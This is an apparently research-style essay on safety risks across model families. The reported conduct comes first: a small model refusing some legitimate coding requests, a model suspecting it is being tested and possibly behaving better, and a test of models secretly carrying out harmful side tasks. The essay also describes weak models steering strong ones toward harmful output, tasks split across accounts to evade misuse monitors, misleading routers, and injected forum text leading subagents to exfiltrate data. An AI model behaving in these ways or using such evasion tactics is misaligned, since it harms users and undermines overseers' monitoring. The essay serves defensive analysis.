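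A small model could also be used to get the large one to comply with harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues showed at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning that small models can steer a much larger open-weight model toward harmful answers, but their method needs a kind of access to the large model that closed services don't give. Against a closed model, the small model has to rely on ordinary conversation.

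Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested how well this works with more than 600 attacker-target pairs. They removed the refusals from 22 open-weight models so the models would take part, and had them use four known attack methods against 29 targets, some of them closed. They tested 50 harmful requests and counted an attack on a request as successful if any of up to 25 attempts succeeded.

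They measured each model's capability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. The gap between an attacker with score $a$ and a target with score $t$ is

$$\delta=\operatorname{logit}(a)-\operatorname{logit}(t),\qquad \operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For a typical target, the fitted relationship between the gap and the attack success rate is

$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{ASR})=1.73\,\delta-0.79.$$

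Suppose the target scores 80% on MMLU-Pro. By this formula, an attacker that also scores 80% succeeds on about 31% of requests, one that scores 60% on about 8%, and one that scores 40% on about 2%. A small sibling is normally less capable than its flagship, so it would make a poor attacker. If it is a closed model, it may also refuse to take part, and outsiders can't remove its refusals the way the researchers did.

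However, general knowledge is only a rough measure of skill at attacking or resisting attack. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted, probably because of unusually heavy safety training. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledged that a weak model trained to jailbreak others might do much better than the formula predicts, but they considered this a limited problem because such attackers often failed against newer targets. Later experiments by He and colleagues give more reason for concern, because small trained attackers often succeeded against closed models.

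### Does the weak partner have to be a sibling?

Nearly all of these pairings combined models from different companies. Brown and colleagues paired open models from Alibaba, Meta and others with closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Kaunismaa and colleagues trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on answers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. An attacker who can do this doesn't need a weak model from the flagship's developer.

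Jones and colleagues tested some models from the same family, and the results don't suggest that they work especially well together. When Claude 3 Haiku did the harmful part of the work and Claude 3 Opus the difficult part, the pair succeeded 4.0% of the time on the flawed code, compared with 3.0% for Haiku alone. On the hacking scripts, the pair succeeded 13.1% of the time and Haiku alone 10.8%. Both differences are within the margin of error. With Mixtral in Haiku's place, the success rates were 31.3% and 21.5%.

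Haiku did badly mainly because it refused too often. It complied with some of the hacking requests but almost always refused to write the flawed code. The experiment is therefore a poor test of pairing a strong model with a capable, very lightly safeguarded model from the same developer. It does suggest that a weak partner's usefulness depends on how readily it complies and how well it can use the strong model's work, neither of which requires the two models to share a developer.

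Real attackers also combine models from different companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probable Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for another company's video model. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that a group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to research and refine automated phishing that they wanted to run on DeepSeek. These cases don't show whether combining models made the attackers more successful. OpenAI also sees only the activity on its own service, so its reports can't show how common such combinations are.

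If a developer withdrew its small model, an attacker could usually replace it with an open model whose refusals have been removed. Withdrawing the small model would matter only if it offered something that open models didn't. It might be easy to jailbreak but more capable than any model the attacker could run. It might also be faster or come with better tools, which Brown and colleagues count as real advantages even to an attacker who already has a copy of the same model. A developer can check for this by comparing its small model with the best open models on the kinds of task where pairing helps.

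Keeping the small model available may also make some attackers easier to catch. If an attacker uses it alongside the flagship on the same service, the developer can see the harmful requests to the small model, which are much easier to recognize than the harmless-looking ones to the flagship, and suspend the account on both. If the developer withdraws the lightly guarded model, some attackers could switch to a weak model on their own computers, and the developer would then see only the harmless-looking requests.

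This argument is weaker against careful attackers, who have good reason to choose a partner model that nobody monitors. It also assumes that the developer links a user's activity across sibling models. A developer that monitors each model separately may never combine the evidence it has from both.

### Watching requests together

A monitor that judges each request separately will miss most divided tasks, because the pieces resemble ordinary questions. Brown and colleagues tested whether Llama Guard 3, a newer version of the classifier used in the earlier transfer experiments, could distinguish pieces of harmful questions from pieces of acceptable ones. It scored 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training it on examples of the same attack raised the score to 0.76.

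They then built a monitor that stores up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and judges them together. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge, this raised the score from 0.71 to 0.86. But attackers could hide their requests among many innocent ones. When they set the monitor to catch 90% of the attackers, fewer than one in five of the users it flagged were attackers. In real traffic, where attackers are presumably much rarer than in the test, the proportion would be lower.

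A monitor also has to act before the attacker has all the pieces. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) compared 14 ways of using a Gemma 4 model to monitor divided tasks. Ten could stay within the false-alarm limit, and these caught 78% to 96% of the harmful tasks. But they scored only 0.06 to 0.50 on a measure that reflects how early in the task the first warning comes, and the monitor that caught the most tasks scored 0.17. A late warning may still help a developer find and ban an attacker, but the attacker will already have the answers given before it.

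Spreading a task across several accounts makes it even harder to detect. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), a standard monitor caught almost every attack whose pieces arrived one after another, but only 20% of those split among several AI agents. A monitor that compared activity across accounts caught distributed misuse 30% earlier in the attack and added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. It also helped against jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same jailbreak on different accounts.

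Another approach, from *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026), searches past requests for ones that seem to serve the same goal, even if their wording or subject differs, then judges them as a group. According to the paper, attackers could evade the search by using more accounts or adding unrelated requests. Its experiments don't show how common such attacks are in practice, since measuring that would require private usage records.

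Better monitoring of this kind may have a limit. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers attackers whose accounts the service can't connect. If three accounts each ask for one part of a harmful program, they may belong to three programmers with ordinary jobs, or to one attacker who will put the parts together elsewhere. If the requests and account details are the same in both cases, any monitor that relies on them has to treat both cases alike. Understanding the requests better doesn't help, because the missing information is who receives the answers.

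To test this, Sun and colleagues built 91 harmful programming tasks and collected 11,393 innocent requests for the same pieces of functionality. To be useful, a monitor could block no more than 1% of these requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. None of the ten policies they tested stopped the attacks within those limits.

One of the ten monitors had exact information about which piece each request provided, which no real monitor would have. When it added up the pieces across all users, it stopped every attack but blocked 22% of the innocent requests for the same functionality. When it added them up separately for each account, it blocked no innocent requests, but attackers who opened new accounts always succeeded.

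A monitor has a better chance of stopping attacks if ordinary users return under recognizable accounts and attackers don't. If attackers had only one try, an ideal monitor in the most favorable arrangement could stop every attack while blocking about 0.8% of innocent requests. With two tries, attackers succeeded 37% of the time, and with sixteen, 92%. These figures come from constructed traffic and synthetic tasks, so they are better evidence of what could go wrong than of how often it would.

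Sun and colleagues conclude that developers need either evidence from outside the requests, such as reliable identity checks, or ways to make new accounts and repeated attempts expensive. Brown and colleagues also suggest stronger identity or payment checks, and note that opening many accounts can itself look suspicious. Kaunismaa and colleagues propose vetting users before giving them advanced scientific help, which could also limit training other models on harmless answers.

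Well-funded attackers can still get many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account. Anthropic eventually connected the accounts, so large campaigns can leave traces, but an attacker who needs only a few dozen answers would leave far fewer.

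Companies can also compare what they find. According to Axios, OpenAI confirmed that one actor it had disrupted was the one Anthropic had described in a threat report. Such cooperation could partly make up for each company seeing only its own half of the work, but it can't reveal what an attacker does with an open-weight model on a private computer.

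## Small models inside products: fallbacks, routers and subagents

In the attacks described so far, the attacker chose which models to use, but in many products the developer chooses. A customer who picked one model gets some of the work from another, so tests of the picked model cover only part of what the customer gets. Anthropic passes certain risky requests from Claude Fable 5 to the less capable Opus 4.8. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, ChatGPT switched people to smaller models once they had used up their allowance. Coding assistants let a large model delegate reading and routine jobs to a small one.

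### Fable 5's fallback to Opus 4.8

Fable 5 has the same parameters as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners. The difference is that Fable 5 has extra classifiers, according to Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

Suppose a user asks Fable 5 to help exploit a flaw in a web browser. A probe, which detects patterns in the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and flags this conversation. A separate language model then examines it, and the two results together determine whether Fable 5 may answer. If it may not, Anthropic's own apps use Opus 4.8 instead and tell the user about the switch. According to Anthropic, developers who use its programming interface get a refusal with a stated reason, unless they write their own fallback or opt in to an automatic one.

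The classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (here, attempts to collect answers for training a rival model). Two days after the launch, Anthropic extended the fallback to requests about developing advanced language models.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that fewer than 5% of sessions involve a fallback, but some users will see fallbacks much more often. For now, Anthropic has most requests about biology and chemistry fall back. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: The System Card*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, calls the range of affected biology questions sometimes comically broad. The blog Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's system card, reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts at Terminal-Bench, a programming test, switched to Opus 4.8 partway through.

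### Why a weaker model can be the safer choice

Franco's cybersecurity attacks succeeded far more often on Opus 4.8 than on Fable 5, so the case for sending cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 depends on what each model can do once it complies. The table gives Anthropic's results for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. The Mythos 5 results show what Fable 5 could do without its classifiers.

| Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
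|---|---|---|
| Write a working exploit for known Firefox flaws | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| Complete the steps toward an exploit in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78% | 40% |
| Find a new flaw in open-source software that allows writing to memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |

Opus 4.8 is a poor substitute for Mythos 5 at writing Firefox exploits, but it is nearly as good at reproducing known flaws. To see why this matters, let $q$ be the share of dangerous requests that the classifiers catch, $L$ the large model's success rate on a task, and $S$ the fallback model's. If the developer simply refuses every flagged request, an attacker who asks once succeeds with probability

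$$(1-q)L.$$

If the fallback model answers flagged requests, the probability is

$$(1-q)L+qS.$$

Suppose the classifiers catch 95% of dangerous requests (an invented figure). An attacker's chance of success with Firefox exploits would fall from 88.4% without classifiers to 12.8% with the fallback, or to 4.4% with outright refusal. For known flaws, the fallback would only reduce it from 83.8% to 78.4%. Opus 4.8's own safeguards would lower these numbers somewhat.

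A fallback therefore protects well against harmful tasks the smaller model can't do, but poorly against those both models can do. But Anthropic also sells Opus 4.8 separately, so an attacker can use it directly. The fallback adds risk only if it gives people access they wouldn't otherwise have. That could happen if a developer stopped selling an older model but kept using it as a fallback for a newer one.

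The timing of the switch could also matter. On the Chrome test, Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns. Opus 4.8 could then take over a job the stronger model had already started, much as in the experiments where attackers paired two models. Anthropic considers the two models' performance on cybersecurity tasks nearly identical, which suggests the early turns gave little advantage.

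The protection also weakens as the fallback model improves. In June, Anthropic's rule was that the apps fall back to the most recent Opus model, and the company has since released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. In *Claude Opus 5: The System Card*, Mowshowitz judges Opus 5 closer to Mythos 5 than to Opus 4.8 on the dangerous tasks, and marginally better than Mythos 5 at virology. Switching a virology request from Fable 5 to an equally able model would remove no dangerous ability, so protection would depend entirely on the second model's own safeguards, which trigger 85% less often than Fable 5's. Mowshowitz asks why Fable 5 needs stricter biology classifiers than Opus 5. He reports Anthropic's explanation that Opus 5 has other weaknesses, such as checking its own work unproductively and misjudging the scope of a task.

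The gap has lasted longer in cybersecurity. Anthropic reports that the later Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of its cybersecurity tests, so switching from Mythos 5.1 to Opus 5 would still considerably reduce cybersecurity ability.

### What the testers attacked

Much of the evidence for Fable 5's safeguards comes from attacks on another model in its family. The launch announcement mentions more than 1,000 hours of outside testing without a universal jailbreak, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* repeats the figure. But according to the system card, the public contest, with about 100,000 attempts and roughly 1,000 hours of effort, ran on a version of Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. A smaller private contest on Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions, none of them successful.

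The public contest produced two jailbreaks, each limited to a single task. This is good evidence about the classifier that reads the conversation, because both models used the same one, but weaker evidence about the probe, which Anthropic has to train separately for each model. Participants had no programming access for automated attacks and couldn't rewind a conversation after a block, so an attacker with better tools might have done better.

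Other testers had more success. Trajectory Labs, which also worked mostly on the modified Opus 4.8, found a way to exploit a Firefox flaw and then took five days to adapt it to the final safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute tested the final safeguards on Fable 5 and found a jailbreak for single questions about hacking within hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get several steps of a longer attack, but not reliably a complete one.

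Anthropic also built an automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 that did not refuse requests. The attacker could take up to 400 turns, break a task into pieces and start over after being blocked. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 under their normal safeguards. Anthropic had chosen tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually do, so someone who wanted one of these tasks done would have little reason to attack Fable 5. The 5% is therefore weak evidence of how much help an attacker could get from the whole family.

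A smaller test came closer to what users encounter. In about 440 investigations, an investigating model tried to get harmful help from Fable 5 with the fallback switched on. Over half of the conversations fell back to Opus, and the combination was still less susceptible to misuse than Opus 4.8 alone. Anthropic calls the test lightweight, and it covers misuse in general, so it doesn't establish how the fallback performs against a skilled hacker.

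With GPT-5.6's retry option, OpenAI lets the user decide whether to switch to a less capable model. The safety argument is the same as for Fable 5, and it is weak for the same reason, which is that the less capable model still needs strong safeguards. OpenAI treats Terra and Luna, like Sol, as High capability in both biology and cybersecurity. Retrying is only a minor inconvenience for an honest user whose harmless request set off a classifier by mistake, but the option is also convenient for an attacker, though he could have selected the other model anyway.

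### GPT-5's router

A fallback is triggered by a suspicious request, while a router picks a model for every request, usually to save time and money. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the router ChatGPT used when GPT-5 launched in August 2025. It sent most questions to a fast model, gpt-5-main, and harder ones to a slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. The choice depended on the type of conversation, its difficulty, the tools needed and any explicit request, such as to think hard. OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as users' decisions to switch models. Once a user reached the usage limit, a mini version of each model handled the remaining queries.

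Someone who checks facts with gpt-5-thinking in the morning could therefore be relying on gpt-5-thinking-mini by the afternoon. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the larger model answered 55% correctly and 40% wrongly without using the web. The mini version answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, so it apparently gave no answer to about half of the questions. Not answering helps avoid errors, but the mini version was wrong on more than half of the questions it did answer, so a user who had learned to trust the larger model's answers would have trusted the mini version's too much.

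The two full-sized models also differed in safety. When OpenAI wrapped requests about non-violent crime in known jailbreaks, gpt-5-thinking avoided unsafe answers 99.5% of the time and gpt-5-main, the fast model, 93.4%, so the fast model failed about thirteen times as often. An attacker would want the router to choose the fast model, and Shafran and colleagues showed in 2025 that the text of a request can influence a router's choice. A developer that relies on a router to send risky requests to its most robust model has to test the router against attempts to mislead it.

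Developers who used OpenAI's API avoided the problem because they selected a model directly. For ChatGPT, OpenAI planned to combine the fast and reasoning models into one. The GPT-5.6 generation partly does this. OpenAI reports how its models perform at different levels of reasoning effort, which means a single model can think briefly or at length. The different sizes also have their own names and prices, so a customer can more easily notice a change from Sol to Luna than a change between two models that both appear as GPT-5.

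### A report from a subagent

In a subagent design, one model leads a job and gives parts of it to others. Anthropic offers its small model Claude Haiku 5.5 for this purpose. Clubic's *Anthropic dévoile Haiku 5.5* describes Opus 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5 directing a coding project and handing Haiku the simple tasks. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5* lists other intended uses, including summaries, browser use and compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that it fits in a model's memory. Haiku costs 50 cents per million tokens of output for most requests, which makes it attractive for any job that involves reading a lot of text, much of which may come from strangers.

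Suppose a user asks a coding assistant to repair a program that no longer works with a payment service. The large model makes a plan and assigns a small one to read the service's documentation and user forum, where one post contains hidden instructions. If the small model follows them, it may do damage directly with whatever tools it has, for example by sending a file to an outside address. It may also write a report recommending a software package that the attacker controls. The large model receives only the report, which comes from a helper it assigned to the task, and it may install the package with all of the user's permissions.

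A false statement in the report that looks like an ordinary finding can have the same effect as a hidden instruction, and training the large model to ignore hidden instructions won't help it recognize a false claim. Compaction could make this worse, because a false statement in the condensed record may influence the rest of the job after the original page is no longer in context.

But a small reader can also protect a large model. A summary may leave out the hidden instructions, and the large model then never encounters them. Whether delegation helps or hurts depends on three probabilities. Let $s$ be the chance that an injection misleads the small model, $r$ the chance that the large model acts on the resulting report, and $\ell$ the chance that the same injection would have misled the large model directly. Leaving aside any damage the small model does with its own tools, delegation increases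 the risk when

$$s\,r>\ell.$$

A Gray Swan test of 1,130 injection attacks in 28 scenarios provides rough values for two of the three. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports a 5.9% chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds against Claude Sonnet 5, and a 2.0% chance against the larger Opus 5. At these rates, using Sonnet 5 as the reader increases the risk if Opus 5 acts on more than about a third of the misleading reports.

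### How siblings compare on prompt injection

Smaller models often resist prompt injection less well than larger ones in the same family, but the differences can be small. On OpenAI's search and function-calling test, the three GPT-5.6 models scored within 0.05 of one another, and Terra scored highest. All three scored at least 0.999 on a test with connectors, which link a model to services such as email. OpenAI's older GPT-5.4 reasoning model scored 0.697 on the first test, compared with 0.897 for Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model. A developer who replaced GPT-5.4 with Luna would have made the product considerably more resistant to injection.

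Differences between companies can also be larger than differences between models in the same family. In the comparison The Space Lab reports, at least one of 15 attacks succeeded against Sol 20.0% of the time, more than three times the rate for Sonnet 5. Switching to a flagship therefore won't necessarily fix a product whose reading model is vulnerable to attacks.

According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's leading models against attackers who adapted to it in coding and computer-use tests, but in another test, from Gray Swan, its larger siblings Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 both held up better. Most of the remaining weakness was in graphical computer use, where a model operates programs through the screen. Anthropic recommends Haiku 5.5 for browser work, which is similar.

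The safeguards around a model can matter more than the model. For its June system card, Anthropic tested prompt injections written by professional attackers in 129 browser environments, with ten attempts in each. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the models used extended thinking.

| Model | No added safeguards | Safeguards then in use | Updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
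| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 6.5% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.08% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 50.7% | 24.7% | 1.16% |

Sonnet 4.6 was clearly the most vulnerable to attack without safeguards, but with the updated safeguards it did far better than an unprotected Mythos 5. With the safeguards in use at the time, attacks succeeded thirteen times as often on Mythos 5 as on the less capable Opus 4.8, so a stronger model doesn't automatically make a safer browsing assistant. Opus 5 later did better without safeguards, with 3.7% of attacks succeeding. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that none succeeded in the 129 scenarios with Anthropic's product safeguards.

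Turning extended thinking on or off can also change the result. In Anthropic's coding test, 7.0% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 with thinking on and 17.4% with it off. In the browser test without added safeguards, attempts succeeded more often with thinking on (31.5%) than with it off (17.8%). A product that switches thinking off to save money may therefore become safer for one kind of task and less safe for another.

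All of these tests give the hostile material to a single model and measure what that model does. They don't measure $r$, the chance that a large model acts on a misled helper's report. So they can show that a small model is easily misled, but not how much this endangers the model that relies on it.

### Limiting what a misled model can do

A larger model can't make up for a badly designed product. VentureBeat describes an attack on Claude Cowork, an assistant that works with files on a user's computer. The security company PromptArmor hid instructions in a file disguised as a "skill" document. The assistant then sent private data out through an Anthropic address that the product's restrictions allowed. The attack worked with both Claude Haiku and Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time.

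The most dependable remedy is to give few permissions to a model that reads untrusted material. Anthropic points out that injections are especially dangerous when a model can both see private data and take actions for the user. A small model that reads forum posts needs neither the user's files nor a way to send messages. Without them, it can do little damage itself even if it follows a hidden instruction. When a job needs both kinds of access, the product can restrict their use together. In GPT-5's version of ChatGPT, once the model had fetched data from a connected service, OpenAI limited its browsing to stored copies of web pages so it couldn't leak the data through a live request. The Cowork case shows that such limits have to cover every route by which data can leave, including routes to the developer's own servers.

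A small model with few permissions can still pass a false report to a large model that has more, so the builder has to treat the report as untrusted too. OpenAI trains its models to prioritize system messages over developer messages and developer messages over user messages, and to ignore instructions inside web pages and other tool results. A subagent's report should be treated like a tool result, even though it comes from a model in the same family. The builder can also restrict the report's format. If the large model needs only a version number or a yes-or-no answer, ordinary software can reject anything else. An open-ended research report can't be restricted this way, so the large model or a separate checker should look at the original source before an action that is hard to undo. This check reduces the savings from using a small model.

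Another option is to check actions regardless of which model was misled. According to The Space Lab, Anthropic's "auto mode," the product safeguard behind Opus 5's result of zero, scans what the model reads and has a separate classifier review risky actions before they happen. The Space Lab also recommends human approval for high-impact actions. Approval works best when the person can recognize a suspicious action. VentureBeat reports that Simon Willison, the researcher who coined the term "prompt injection," told readers after reviewing Cowork that he doesn't think it's fair to expect this of ordinary users.

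A builder has to test the assembled product to find out whether the remedies work. The builder could run the same attacks on the large model reading the input directly, on the small model alone, and on the two together, and count how often each setup leads to a harmful action. The difference between the first and last rates is the risk that delegation adds or removes. If the product has a router or fallback, the builder also has to test each path, including what happens after a user reaches a limit or a classifier interrupts a long job.

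The attackers in such a test should be free to adapt. Anthropic warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give false confidence, because a model may resist those and fail against new ones. Its own adaptive tests overstate the risk, because they allow 200 attempts per scenario in coding and computer use, while a real attacker usually doesn't know how the product works and risks detection with every try.

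Test results also go out of date when part of the system changes. Anthropic changes its classifiers and standing instructions on a different schedule from its models, and it describes its June results for Fable 5 on harmful requests as a snapshot. If a builder replaces the small reader with a cheaper one, the large model's test results stay the same, but the builder has to test the pair again.

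## Claude Haiku: lighter safeguards for a less capable model

Anthropic has twice given Haiku, its smallest Claude model, lighter safeguards than larger Claude models because Haiku was less capable and could do less damage. It released Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 and Haiku 5.5 a year later. Haiku 5.5 was so much more capable than Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic added safeguards it hadn't thought necessary for the earlier model.

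### Haiku 4.5 and the AI Safety Levels

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its set of rules for catastrophic risks. In 2025, the policy required Anthropic to choose an AI Safety Level (ASL) for each model it released. Each level is a set of safety and security measures, which are stricter for models with more dangerous abilities. Anthropic released Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3, and Haiku 4.5 under the less strict ASL-2.

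In biology, Level 3 concerns models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create, obtain and use biological weapons. Because Haiku belongs to a smaller class of model, Anthropic aimed only to show that it had not reached this level. The company ran automated tests but no trials with human participants or adversarial testing by experts. It also skipped the testing by government partners that it had arranged for earlier models, because it didn't consider Haiku a frontier model, one of the most capable available.

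Anthropic mainly compared Haiku with Sonnet 4, which it had released under Level 2 in May 2025. It reports that Haiku scored clearly lower than Sonnet 4 on three of five biology tests. On one of these, a long virology task, Haiku scored 0.17 and Sonnet 4 scored 0.58. On a similar task, Haiku scored 0.76, above Sonnet 4's 0.60 but below Opus 4.1's 0.85. The fifth test covered evading the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. On the only part that earlier models were far from mastering, Haiku scored 0.50, slightly above the 0.42 of Sonnet 4.5, a Level 3 model.

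Haiku solved 36.6% of a set of difficult programming tasks, nearly the same rate as Sonnet 4 and well below the 50% threshold for a closer look at its autonomy. The policy had no formal threshold for hacking. Haiku solved 15 of 32 hacking challenges at least once in 30 attempts, compared with 22 for Sonnet 4.

As a sensible precaution, Anthropic tested several versions of Haiku, including some without refusals, and reported results for the one that scored highest on most tests. The results support the choice of Level 2. But they mostly show that Haiku resembled Sonnet 4, so how reassuring they are depends on how sound Anthropic's earlier decision about that model was.

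### A well-behaved small model

The safety level depends on what a model could help someone do, not on how it tends to behave. To test behavior, an automated audit had Sonnet 4.5 try to provoke models into bad behavior, such as deceiving users or helping terrorists, and then grade 830 of the resulting conversations. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims to lower the entry barrier for advanced AI models* reports that Haiku 4.5 misbehaved less than Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, by a statistically significant margin.

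Anthropic was more cautious in the system card, which calls the improvement over Sonnet 4.5 slight and says Anthropic can't be confident about such a small difference. Haiku speculated that it was being tested in about 9% of the conversations, more than three times the rate for Opus 4.1. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. In another set of scenarios, which tempt a model into blackmail and other crimes, Haiku's suspicion of being tested was enough of a problem that Anthropic declined to publish the full results.

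Anthropic also didn't examine Haiku's internal workings for signs of hidden problems, because it wanted to save that effort for more capable models. Some of its evidence that Haiku behaves well came from examining Sonnet 4.5, which it considered similar.

Haiku's caution also made it less helpful. In a test of coding requests, with the instructions Anthropic adopted for the release, Haiku 4.5 refused 99.2% of malicious requests and Sonnet 4.5 refused 95.5%. But Haiku helped with only 87.7% of legitimate requests, while Sonnet helped with all of them. Haiku was apparently worse at telling malicious requests from legitimate ones, and it erred toward refusing.

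### Haiku 5.5 and its siblings

Haiku 5.5 is the first Haiku with built-in safeguards for a narrow set of high-risk cybersecurity requests, according to CNA's *Anthropic launches third Claude 5.5 model, expanding AI lineup before planned IPO*. Help Net Security reports that these safeguards allow more kinds of defensive work than those on Sonnet 5.5. They still block penetration testing, which is trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Security professionals can apply to Anthropic for looser restrictions.

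The table compares the three Claude 5.5 models. Anthropic switched off the cybersecurity safeguards for the hacking challenges, and it measured refusals without the extra protections that its products add. The hacking result for Haiku comes from a pre-release version.

| Test | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-stage hacking challenges completed | 3.3% | 46.1% | 67.6% |
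| Malicious coding requests refused | 84.3% | 85.2% | 81.0% |
| Harmful computer-use tasks refused | 82.6% | 79.5% | 79.5% |

Haiku is far less capable at hacking than its sibling models, but it isn't noticeably more willing to help with harmful work. It refused more malicious coding requests than Opus, and more computer-use tasks than either sibling, but these gaps are too small to rank the models. Anthropic ran each of the 61 coding requests ten times, and Haiku's lead over Opus was equivalent to about two requests. Its lead on computer use was three or four tasks out of 112.

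Haiku's training to refuse seems about as effective as that of other Claude models, so Anthropic's lighter treatment of Haiku lies in the safeguards around the model. Of the models compared in Anthropic's tests, Opus 5.5 refused the smallest share of malicious requests and helped with the largest share of legitimate security work, so Anthropic relies more on classifiers to keep it from helping attackers.

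Help Net Security reports that Haiku 5.5 did worse than before in long conversations about weapons when researchers gave it no standing instructions. Developers who build directly on the model choose their own instructions, and Anthropic advises them to add their own safeguards.

### What the policy asks of a model behind the frontier

By the time of Haiku 5.5, Anthropic was using version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In applying it, Anthropic still assesses catastrophic risk before releasing a model that doesn't advance the frontier, but the assessment can rest largely on comparisons with more capable models.

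The first biological and chemical threshold, CB-1, covers models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic treats Haiku 5.5 as having reached it. On four automated tests, Haiku roughly matched or beat Sonnet 5 but scored lower than Opus 5. Anthropic again ran no tests with experts or other human participants, because Haiku isn't at the frontier. Anthropic released Haiku with the filters it uses on Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 to screen for attempts to get help with such weapons.

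The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new kinds of weapons. Anthropic reasoned that Haiku hasn't reached CB-2 because it is well below Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 in capability, and none of those models has reached it. Anthropic used the same reasoning to conclude that Haiku can't dramatically speed up AI research.

This is a reasonable way to save effort if the small model is weaker at everything that matters. Anthropic found one exception: Haiku did better than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on part of a test that asked for predictions about the properties of RNA sequences. Haiku had trouble using its predictions to design new sequences, so the exception probably doesn't matter for weapons. But a comparison of overall scores would have missed it, which is a good reason to run at least the automated tests on every model in the family.

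The comparison also depends on a sound judgment about the largest model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data about its best model and then decides by feel, without saying what score would have crossed the threshold. He still thinks most of the decisions are good. If one of them were wrong, though, Anthropic would need to reassess every smaller model it had cleared by comparison. The thresholds can also change, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists recent updates to those for novel weapons and automated AI research.

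Comparisons with more capable models are less useful for assessing the risk that a model acts in ways its developer didn't intend. Anthropic acknowledges that a less capable model can still pose this risk, so it tested whether Haiku could secretly carry out a harmful task while doing an assigned job. On one test, when an automated monitor couldn't read the model's reasoning, Haiku succeeded 6% of the time and Opus 5.5 49%. Haiku often declined to try, and the monitor caught most of its attempts.

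### Safeguards in proportion to ability

These decisions follow the principle that safeguards should match what a model can do, which Anthropic also applied to other models in the months before Haiku 5.5. Because Sonnet 5 was much less capable at hacking than Mythos 5, Anthropic gave it safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Help Net Security's *Claude Sonnet 5 includes safeguards against dangerous cyber use* (2026) reports that Sonnet 5 couldn't develop a working exploit. For the much more capable Opus 5.5, Anthropic temporarily chose a wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it worked on reducing false alarms.

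False alarms are the main reason not to put the strictest safeguards on every model. A classifier that blocks a dangerous request to Opus may prevent a real attack. The same classifier on Haiku would turn away just as many honest users, but most of the dangerous requests it blocked would be ones Haiku couldn't have fulfilled.

The earlier formula for outright refusal shows how far the principle can go. If a model completes a share $A$ of harmful tasks without safeguards, and safeguards stop a share $q$ of those successes, the model still completes a share $R=(1-q)A$ of the tasks.

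Suppose, to use an invented figure, that safeguards stop 95% of Opus 5.5's successes on the multi-stage hacking challenges. Opus would then complete $0.05\times67.6\%=3.4\%$ of the challenges, and Haiku with no cybersecurity safeguards would complete 3.3%. By this measure, an unprotected Haiku would be no more of a weak point in the model family than a well-protected Opus.

The formula can also be turned around to find how strong the safeguards must be for a given remaining risk:

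$$q=1-\frac{R}{A}.$$

| Success rate the developer will accept | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | 0% | 92.8% | 95.1% |
| 1% | 69.7% | 97.8% | 98.5% |
| 0.1% | 97.0% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

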